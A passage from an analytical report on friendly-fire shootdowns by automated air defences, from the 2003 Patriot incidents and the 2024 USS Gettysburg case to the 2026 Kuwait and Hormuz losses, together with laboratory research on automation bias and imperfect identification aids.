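Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. According to the Washington Post, the control centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the centre's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring up the launchers, followed by an automatic launch before anyone could check the track's speed. Riggs published this ten months before Central Command released its summary, and Hawley's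 team had read documents from the inquiries. Together, the two accounts are fairly strong evidence that nobody gave an explicit order to fire.

Nobody can check the inquiries' findings against a recording like the one the Aegis system made in 1988. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and soldiers had often complained about the recorders breaking down.

### Why the standby rule failed

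The standby rule protected against sudden launches like the one on 22 March, when a missile left before the crew could react. But it combined preparing to fire with permission to fire, which air-defence doctrine keeps separate. With the battery in automatic mode, ordering the launchers from standby to ready also let the software fire them, so the director could not have them ready and waiting for approval. Semi-automatic mode requires that approval, but according to Hawley it did not give crews enough automated support against ballistic missiles.

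The rule also depended on an officer at one location remembering which mode the batteries elsewhere were in. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The rule gave the least protection when it was most needed, because an officer who saw an alarming track would want the launchers ready, and readying them removed the safeguard.

Standby gave officers a chance to check a target again but did not require them to. Riggs's sources said that at another battery, about 100 miles farther south, the other F/A-18 changed on the screen from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Officers there had orders to launch, but they were farther from the front and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. This is only one case, from unnamed sources, but it suggests that the crew near Karbala could have found the error with its own equipment if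 it had had time.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unjustified, and Central Command ultimately disciplined nobody.

### Interference, software or IFF

Central Command's summary did not explain why a fighter looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had already suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that such interference might come from another Patriot battery nearby.

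A radar calculates distance by timing an echo, multiplying the delay by the speed of light and halving the result. If a neighbouring radar's pulse also bounces off the aircraft and arrives a ten-thousandth of a second after the radar's own echo, light could have travelled 30 kilometres in that time, so the radar registers a second object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because the radar is pointed upwards, this false object also appears higher than the aircraft, and it moves as the aircraft moves. Postol calculates that, for certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of an Iraqi ballistic missile.

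The circumstances fit this explanation. Coalition forces had deployed about 60 batteries in the region, and John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together. But Postol had no radar recordings to test the explanation, and called it a guess.

If interference was the cause, the agreement between the two batteries near Karbala was weak evidence of a real target. Each radar could have helped produce the other's false track, so their reports were not independent. The operators took the second report as confirmation of the first.

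Interference would also limit what IFF could do. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found White's F/A-18 while searching for one. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but even a perfect one might not have saved White, because the crew had fired at a point in the sky where there was nothing to answer an IFF signal.

IFF was nevertheless a serious problem across the coalition. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive described electronic identification as having "low reliability". In earlier tests, interrogations from too many radars had overloaded the aircraft's transponders.

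Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot's software and doubted that Raytheon understood it well enough. Raytheon's spokesman cited the Defense Science Board and replied that two of the main shortfalls went beyond the Patriot, referring to identification and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. The reply as quoted left out a third shortfall the board had named, the Patriot's own operating philosophy, displays and software.

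### Hawley's causal model

The general who commissioned Hawley's study wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, not another account of the two nights. Hawley answered with a causal model that begins with the system's designers.

The Patriot's designers automated as many functions as they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and crew training did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested that assumption.

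Patriot's success against Scuds in the 1991 war seemed to confirm that the system was reliable, and units afterwards taught their crews to trust it without question. Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Soldiers learned to carry out a fixed procedure quickly and were evaluated on the same procedure, so they and their commanders thought the crews were ready for combat. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and battalion control centres. The inquiry concluded that such a deadly weapon needed much better trained crews.

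The RAF board's findings independently support part of this model. The board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. According to the Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley's best evidence that this is more than hindsight is his 1992 working paper, which warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. By Hawley's own account, a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. His review of old test reports also found early signs of the problems. Evaluators had usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could deal with later, but nobody followed up. Hawley found no mention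 of the *Vincennes* shootdown in the Patriot documents on human performance, although it was well known among specialists.

The model is less useful for deciding which cause mattered most. Hawley describes it as broad and conceptual, and does not try to trace the operators' actions step by step. Many other crews presumably had the same training and trusted the same software but did not shoot down a friendly aircraft, and Hawley does not compare them with the crews that did.

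The Defense Science Board agreed with Hawley that operators needed more control and harder training, but gave more weight to equipment outside the battery. It wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It wanted better IFF, better links with other air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

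The board's explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, because a crew with proper communications might have learned whose aircraft it was. Without them, even a better-trained crew would have had few ways to find out. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries and the control centre were in contact, and this spread the error. Better links would probably not have helped unless they brought in information from outside the battalion.

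### Trusting the system as trained

Hawley concludes that the crews showed automation bias. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he also writes that they did what they had been trained to do, and traces their failings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. These claims can both be true, because automation bias covers excessive reliance on automation whatever its cause.

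The term "automation bias" fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they relied on a wrong label, but it explains little about why they relied on it. The Army had allowed its crews to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the label, and the crew had no wider view of the airspace to contradict it. Even a careful person with only this crew's training might have fired. Telling such crews to be more vigilant would not have helped much without also telling them about the misclassifications found in tests.

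Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks, and its commander had angrily demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. Commanders had put launchers on standby because they no longer wanted the system to fire by itself. Operators still accepted the false track, partly because two batteries had reported it. But if Hawley's account is right, the launch happened because an officer misunderstood what the order would do, not because the officer trusted the software to decide.

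It is also uncertain whether everyone followed their training that night. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, but its summary gave no details.

The next day, fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the officers' distrust would have kept them from firing at it too.

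## Investigations of friendly aircraft shot down since 2024

Since December 2024, American and allied forces have mistakenly shot down five US fighter aircraft in three incidents in the Middle East. The US Navy has published its investigation of the first, in which the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The Navy blacked out much of the 152-page report, including many of the conclusions. Far less is known about the other two incidents.

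The *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, as the *Vincennes* did in 1988. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the *Gettysburg* as the first cruiser of its class to have a deep modernization, which included major upgrades to its air-defence equipment.

### The night of 21 December 2024

The *Gettysburg* commanded the strike group's air defence against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. But the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the air strikes of 21 December. Sailors in its control room did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would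 return or how the Houthis might respond.

Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline, in Greenwich time. The strikes began around 17:00. Link 16, the data network US ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and identities, went down at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports, citing an official, that the carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air.

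Later that night the jets flew back to the carrier. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. Between 23:25 and 23:26 the cruiser launched two missiles at what its crew took for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The first jet was coming in to land when its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit, and a helicopter crew later pulled them from the sea. The pilot of the second jet tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind and exploded in the water. The *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

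### How the friendly identities disappeared

The crew had several ways to identify an approaching aircraft as friendly, but all of them were weakened that night. The table draws on Air Force Times, The Aviationist and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Source of identity | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plan | When and how the jets will return | The air-defence briefing did not reach every unit |
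| Link 16 | Each jet's report of its own position and identity | Repeated outages, and faults in handling the position reports |
| IFF | An encrypted reply to the ship's challenge | Replies were out of date, missing or not matched to other data |
| Ship's radar | A continuous track of each jet | The crew reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A second view from above | Its radar malfunctioned |

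Some of these failures coincided by chance, but others may have had a common cause. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that three kinds of message kept getting stuck in the same Aegis program: position reports from Link 16, encrypted IFF replies, and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. The Navy had delivered the program without telling the ship about these faults.

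Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote at least nine months before the Navy released its findings. Investigators later confirmed that the ship had deficiencies in IFF and in its handling of Link 16 position reports. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other Aegis ships, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is therefore misleading, unless it refers only to broken hardware.

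The Washington Times (2025) reports that the control room changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the F/A-18s as unknown contacts. Their lack of knowledge made the faults more dangerous, because an operator who thinks IFF is working cannot distinguish an aircraft whose reply the ship has lost from one that never replied. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

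According to Eyer, Aegis automatically challenges a target before any missile launch and will not let the crew fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. If a silent fault causes the ship to lose a friendly aircraft's reply, this safeguard permits the launch, as it would against a real missile.

### What a missing reply is worth

A missile never answers an IFF challenge, so how strongly a missing reply suggests a missile depends on how often the ship loses replies from friendly aircraft. A missing reply is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft if the ship loses one friendly reply in 100, but only twice as likely if it loses half.

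The Navy has not published how often the ship lost replies, but assumed figures show how much the rate matters. Suppose jets are returning and the odds are 10 to 1 that a new contact is a jet rather than a missile. If the crew believes the ship loses 1% of replies and hears nothing from the contact, it will conclude that there is a 91% chance the contact is a missile. If the ship is really losing half of the replies, the correct figure is 17%. The previous shift might have discounted a missing reply, but the new shift had no reason to.

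The belief that every jet had landed did even more damage. If it led the crew to start with odds of 10 to 1 that a contact was a missile, a missing reply would have put the chance of a missile at 95%, even if they knew that the ship was losing half of all replies. So telling the new shift about the IFF fault might not have been enough unless someone had also told them that jets were still in the air.

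A missing Link 16 report would have seemed to confirm that an aircraft with no IFF reply was not friendly. If the two systems failed independently and each lost 1% of friendly messages, both messages would be missing for only one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if the same program was delaying both, the missing Link 16 report added little or no evidence. The crew near Karbala in 2003 faced a similar problem when two Patriot radars, possibly interfering with each other, both reported a missile.

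### Signs that the jets were friendly

The Washington Times quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly, but does not list them. Eyer describes several, including a valid encrypted reply that at least one operator on the *Gettysburg* received from the jet the ship later shot down. The crew then turned off a large part of the radar to protect the landing helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody identified it as an incoming missile, so the earlier identification had not carried over.

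According to Eyer, another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the faulty program. Someone on the carrier also said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough to be heard.

The jet's speed may have been another clue. A fighter about to land on a carrier flies at roughly 70 metres a second, about a quarter of the speed of a typical anti-ship cruise missile. The published accounts do not give the speeds the *Gettysburg* recorded, or how far from landing each jet was when the crew first labelled it a missile.

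These details come mostly from Eyer's sources, but the investigators reached a similar conclusion. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. An officer on the *Vincennes* had likewise suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, then dropped the matter.

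### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might have fired on its own side, but the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, did not cancel the engagement or order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

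The strike group used what the Navy calls command by negation, which meant the *Gettysburg* could engage targets on its own authority unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overruled it. This is much like putting a weapon in automatic mode. The risk in both cases is that a confused supervisor will probably wait for more information, and the firing can continue in the meantime.

According to TWZ, people were unsure what the *Gettysburg* was shooting at, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The investigators also criticized poor communication and informality among the commanders. Fatigue may have contributed, according to Business Insider. These findings better explain why the staff were slow to understand what was happening than why nobody ordered a halt as a precaution. Pausing would also have been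 risky, since the group had been under attack that night and more drones might have been on the way.

The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so most of the delay came after the second launch. An immediate order might have spared the second jet a near miss, and the investigators thought the admiral should have prevented that shot. The rest of the delay endangered any other aircraft still returning, possibly including the third F/A-18, but the published accounts do not give the time when the crew targeted it.

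### The captain and the equipment

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good understanding of it. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited what he could do.

Eyer had warned that the Navy tends to blame one captain for failures that began elsewhere. His warning is persuasive about the software, because a crew cannot allow for faults that nobody has disclosed. It is less persuasive about IFF in general, because several sailors told the investigators that the ship's IFF had often failed, which gave people aboard good reason to doubt a missing reply. But they did not properly report the failures to their superiors, and the operators on watch that night did not know about the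 latest one.

The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted partial responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Navy officials say they took disciplinary action but refuse to describe it.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This fits automation bias, since the crew trusted IFF and Link 16 more than those systems' recent performance justified. It resembles an error of omission, because the ship's systems did not identify the aircraft as friendly and the crew did not look hard enough for other evidence. The public accounts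 do not establish whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as cruise missiles. If software did, the crew also made an error of commission by acting on the label.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Iran began attacking American and Kuwaiti targets in Kuwait on 28 February 2026. In March, friendly forces shot down three US F-15E fighters there. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but the press later reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. Neither the US nor Kuwait appears to have published an investigation.

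The two explanations would call for different remedies. If missile batteries on the ground fired, investigators would need to know how the batteries classified the F-15Es and whether American and Kuwaiti units were sharing tracks. If one fighter fired, they would need to know what its pilot saw, what the cockpit equipment displayed and what ground controllers had told the pilot. A single pilot's mistaken belief could also account for all three losses. An error rate should then include them as one misjudgment, because counting three independent mistakes would suggest a much more widespread fault.

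Kuwait's forces shot down 97 ballistic missiles and 283 drones during the Iranian attacks, although neither flies much like an F-15E. Iranian fighters were also a possible threat, since press reports in April revealed that an Iranian F-5 had got through Kuwait's defences. Whoever fired may therefore have had good reason to expect hostile fighters when they misidentified the three F-15Es. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es were sending IFF replies, or whether the Kuwaiti equipment could read them.

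### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way.

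Journalists, including Lee (2026) in *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*, treated this as an admission of friendly fire. The Pentagon's new term, "incorrect targeting", is vaguer than the "apparent case of friendly fire" that the US military acknowledged after the *Gettysburg* shootdown. It could mean that a pilot mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, that software labeled the F-16's track as hostile, or even that a missile fired at a drone locked on to the F-16 instead. Only some of these failures would involve misplaced trust in automation.

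Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Central Command did not identify the type of aircraft responsible. Iran's armed forces had said a day earlier that another F-16 shot it down by mistake, which partly matches the American statement. But an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account on the same day, so the armed forces' claim is weak evidence about the type of aircraft.

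### Comparing the cases

| | *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 | Hormuz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Cruise missiles and drones that night | Iranian missiles and drones over Kuwait | Several drone and missile threats beforehand |
| **State of IFF** | Faulty, unknown to the operators on watch | Not public | Not public |
| **Assumed base rate** | Very high, because the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed | Not public | Not public |
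| **Time to decide** | Enough, according to the investigators | Not public | Not public |
| **Misplaced trust in automation** | Yes, along with other causes | Cannot yet be classified | Cannot yet be classified |

All three incidents happened during or soon after real attacks, which would have made people quicker to see an unknown aircraft as hostile. But a fast-moving threat alone cannot explain them, since most crews under attack do not shoot down their own aircraft. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the recent fighting, and the IFF software fault extended well beyond the *Gettysburg*, yet the *Gettysburg* is the only one of them publicly known to have shot down an American jet. The fault seems to have led to the shootdown in combination with the shift change, the poor coordination and the belief that the jets had landed. With only one such case, nobody can tell how much each of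 these contributed.

Counting only shootdowns also misses some mistaken attacks. Central Command's initial announcement about the *Gettysburg* mentioned the jet that the missile hit but not the near miss. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that the missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

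The time available is the hardest factor to compare. The investigators found that people had enough time to prevent the *Gettysburg* shootdown, but this finding covers the whole strike group and does not establish how long Hodges had. A wrong label can also make the time seem shorter than it is. A cruise missile flying at 280 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in under two minutes, so an officer who believes a contact is a cruise missile will feel pressed to fire at once, even if it is really a jet coming in to land and waiting a little longer would do no harm.

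To classify the Kuwait and Hormuz incidents, investigators would need to establish what the equipment displayed and what the people who fired believed. A pilot who misidentified an aircraft by eye, without relying on automated identification, would have shown neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

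## Laboratory experiments with imperfect identification aids

In a laboratory, researchers can set how often an identification aid is wrong and compare people who have it with people who do not. This comes closer to testing whether the *Gettysburg* crew would have held fire with a working IFF, since the shootdown itself cannot be repeated. Participants have been students, pilots, reservists and soldiers.

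### Compliance and reliance

An operator with a warning system has to decide what to do when it gives an alarm and what to do when it is silent. Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 that false alarms and misses affect these two decisions differently. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. For example, an officer who fires because the screen shows a missile is complying with the system, while one who turns to other work because the screen is empty is relying on it.

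Ideally, compliance (responding to alarms) would depend on the share of alarms that are correct, and reliance (assuming no target is present when the system is silent) would depend on the share of silences that are correct, which falls as the system misses more targets. Operators whose system gives many false alarms but never misses a target should therefore double-check its alarms but not monitor the equipment when it is silent. If false alarms also make them uneasy about silence, they will keep checking the equipment when they could be doing other work, and designers choosing an alarm threshold will find it harder to predict how each kind of error affects operators.

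### False alarms and misses in drone control

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, psychologists at the University of Illinois, tested Meyer's idea with pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots steered it from point to point, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert for gauge failures, but it could miss failures or give false alarms. More misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's account predicted, but more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance.

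In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. Two more had aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Frequent false alerts drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. In another experiment, the unreliable aid helped with the harder task of searching for targets, and its false alarms disrupted the other tasks at least as much as misses did.

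These experiments were statistically weak, partly because participants typically saw only two or three errors of a given kind. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a simpler experiment with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 80 scored trials, and the gauge failed in half of them.

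One group worked without an aid. A second had an aid that was always right. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The last two aids were each right on 48 of 80 trials (60%). The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Always right | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
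|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of alarms that were correct** | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| **Share of silences that were correct** | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| **Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′)** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| **Average time to report a failure** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The measure d′ is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two cases apart. The students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than both those whose aid missed failures and those with no aid. The group with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group in accuracy or speed.

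Dixon and colleagues report no standardized effect sizes, but estimates from their test statistics put the gap between the two unreliable aids at about 1.6 standard deviations in d′ and about 1.4 in response time. Both gaps are very large for psychology, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only seven or eight people. The 95% confidence interval for the d′ gap runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.8.

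False alarms also seemed to affect the joystick task before any alarm had sounded. Tracking error in that period averaged 243 with the aid prone to false alarms and 182 with the one prone to misses, but the difference could be due to chance. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131. The report lists 131 for the perfect aid but states that its users tracked better, so these two figures are probably swapped. The researchers concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

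They offer three possible reasons. First, frequent alarms are distracting in themselves. Second, false alarms are more noticeable than misses, which a person may discover late or never, so false alarms may damage trust in the whole system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* likewise notes that how much people rely on automation may depend on how obvious its errors are. Third, the students may have been looking at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm.

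The last reason deserves more weight than the researchers gave it. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so its users knew at the start of each trial that an alarm was almost certain within 12 seconds and that they would then have to check a gauge that was hard to read. Looking before the alarm would have been sensible preparation, even for someone who fully trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues object that these students took longer to decide, but the students might have been even slower without the early look. The experiment shows that constant false alarms took up attention between alarms, but it is less convincing as evidence that people had stopped trusting the silence.

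### When people overrode the aid

The same experiment shows how often people went along with each kind of advice.

| | Followed a correct alarm | Followed a false alarm | Accepted a correct silence | Accepted a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| **Prone to false alarms** | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| **Prone to misses** | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

The students caught nearly all the aids' misses but accepted about a third of the false alarms. Errors of commission were therefore much more common than errors of omission, even though the students had been warned equally about both aids and had at least 18 seconds to check. An alarm gives people something to confirm, and they may easily misread an unclear gauge as showing what they expect.

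Distrust of the aid also led to errors. Students with the miss-prone aid reported a failure on 18% of the trials in which everything was normal and the aid was silent, about seven times each. They were looking so hard for failures the aid had missed that they raised false alarms themselves. Even students with the perfect aid reported failures on 7% of the trials in which it was correctly silent, which may reflect slight algorithm aversion or only slips.

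Over all 80 trials, people were right about 82% of the time with the aid prone to false alarms and about 89% of the time with the aid prone to misses. They would have scored only 60% by always following the aid, so they were not following it blindly. But judging by d′, they would have done even better without it.

Missed failures and false alarms had equal consequences for the students, but they seldom do for a missile crew. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weapon designers should always prefer misses to false alarms.

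### Does crying wolf make people ignore alarms?

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who had heard dozens of false alarms still responded to 93% of the correct ones. They did not show the strong form of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alarms stop responding even to real ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first, as a careful person should when 44% of alarms are false.

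A study of real air traffic control also failed to find the strong effect. In 2009 Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues published an analysis of 495 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these warnings, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true warnings or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often told a pilot to change course before the warning came.

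These controllers had their own picture of the traffic, and the students had the gauge in front of them, so both could check an alarm quickly. Neither study tested alarms that were wrong as often, or took as much work to check, as those of the buried sensors on the US border. People are more likely to ignore alarms under those conditions, or to switch them off, as someone did on the *Stark*. There is good evidence that false alarms make people respond more slowly, but the evidence that people stop responding comes from particular settings and does not apply to every alarm system.

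The type of error can matter for visual cues as well as sounds. Monfort, a psychologist who worked with the US Army's night vision laboratory, studied augmented reality displays, which add computer-generated markings to a soldier's view. Unreliable markings impaired only some aspects of performance, and which ones depended on the type of error the system made.

### Advice about what to shoot

A gauge alarm indicates only what is there, while other aids recommend an action, which brings them closer to the end of the sensor-to-shooter chain. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared the two kinds of help in a simulated command post, where 18 people had to choose, under a deadline, which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the aid supplied only information for the decision, and three others recommended engagements but left the person differing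 amounts of choice. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell further with any of the three versions that made recommendations than with the version that gave only information. This is probably because people can accept a recommendation without comparing the options, whereas those given only information still have to compare them and may notice that one makes no sense. When the less reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds of version. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to give people information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

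People suffer more from each mistake a good aid makes, but a good aid can still cause less harm overall than a worse one because it makes fewer mistakes. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives wrong advice half as often as one that is right 60% of the time. If people follow 60% of the better aid's wrong advice and 40% of the worse one's, they will make a mistake by following advice on 12% of decisions with the better aid and 16% with the worse.

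### Rifles that identify friends

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of their own and wounded 72. The US Army later developed a version of IFF for foot soldiers, with a laser on the rifle that sends a coded query and a radio transponder on the helmet that answers it. If the answer is valid, the shooter gets the signal "friend". Otherwise the signal is "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or an ally whose transponder has a flat battery.

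In 2001, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues tested students with a simulated identification aid that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. They followed bad advice more often than they rejected good advice, even when the aid was very unreliable, and seemed to take little notice of how reliable it was. The researchers called for tests under more realistic stress.

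Kogler (2003) answered that call with a live-fire experiment in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*. Twelve US military police fired at pop-up targets between 75 and 200 metres away. Each target appeared for three or four seconds or until hit, and its camouflage pattern marked it as friend or enemy. Each round of targets had ten enemies and five friends. The soldiers wore goggles that let in 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with 2% being close to dusk.

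The soldiers shot without an aid, with a perfect aid, and with one that recognized only 60% of friends. To use the aid, a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and heard "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset. Both versions always gave "unknown" for an enemy. Kogler told the soldiers before each round how reliable the aid was.

| Light through the goggles | Friends shot without an aid | With the 60% aid | With the perfect aid |
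|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **10%** | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **2%** | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| **Total** | 83 of 180 | 38 of 180 | 0 of 180 |

Even the poor aid more than halved the number of friends shot. It did not make the soldiers more hesitant, since they failed to hit about one enemy in ten whichever aid they had.

Kogler nevertheless saw signs of misuse. Soldiers wearing the darkest goggles said they depended more on the aid than on their eyes, and they tended to shoot when it wrongly identified a friend as "unknown". Kogler warned that a less reliable aid might even increase friendly fire.

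The individual scores bear on that warning. In each round with the 60% aid, the aid signaled "unknown" for two of the five friends, and no soldier shot more than two friends in a round. This suggests that the soldiers held fire whenever they heard "friend" and that all 38 friends they shot were among the 72 the aid had failed to recognize. If so, they shot 53% of the unrecognized friends, compared with 46% of friends when they had no aid. With the darkest goggles, the figures were 71% and 68%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

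A slight increase would also be reasonable. Ten of the 15 targets were enemies. Once the aid had identified three of the five friends, ten of the remaining 12 targets were enemies, so an "unknown" signal raised the chance of an enemy from 67% to 83%. A soldier who fired a little more readily after hearing it was using the aid correctly. The friends the aid failed to recognize were in roughly as much danger as without it, mainly because the soldiers could hardly see them.

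This experiment is the most realistic of its kind described here, but it was easier than combat in one important way, because the soldiers knew that the aid failed on two out of five friends. On the *Gettysburg*, the new shift did not know that IFF was failing.

### Time pressure and the expectation of attack

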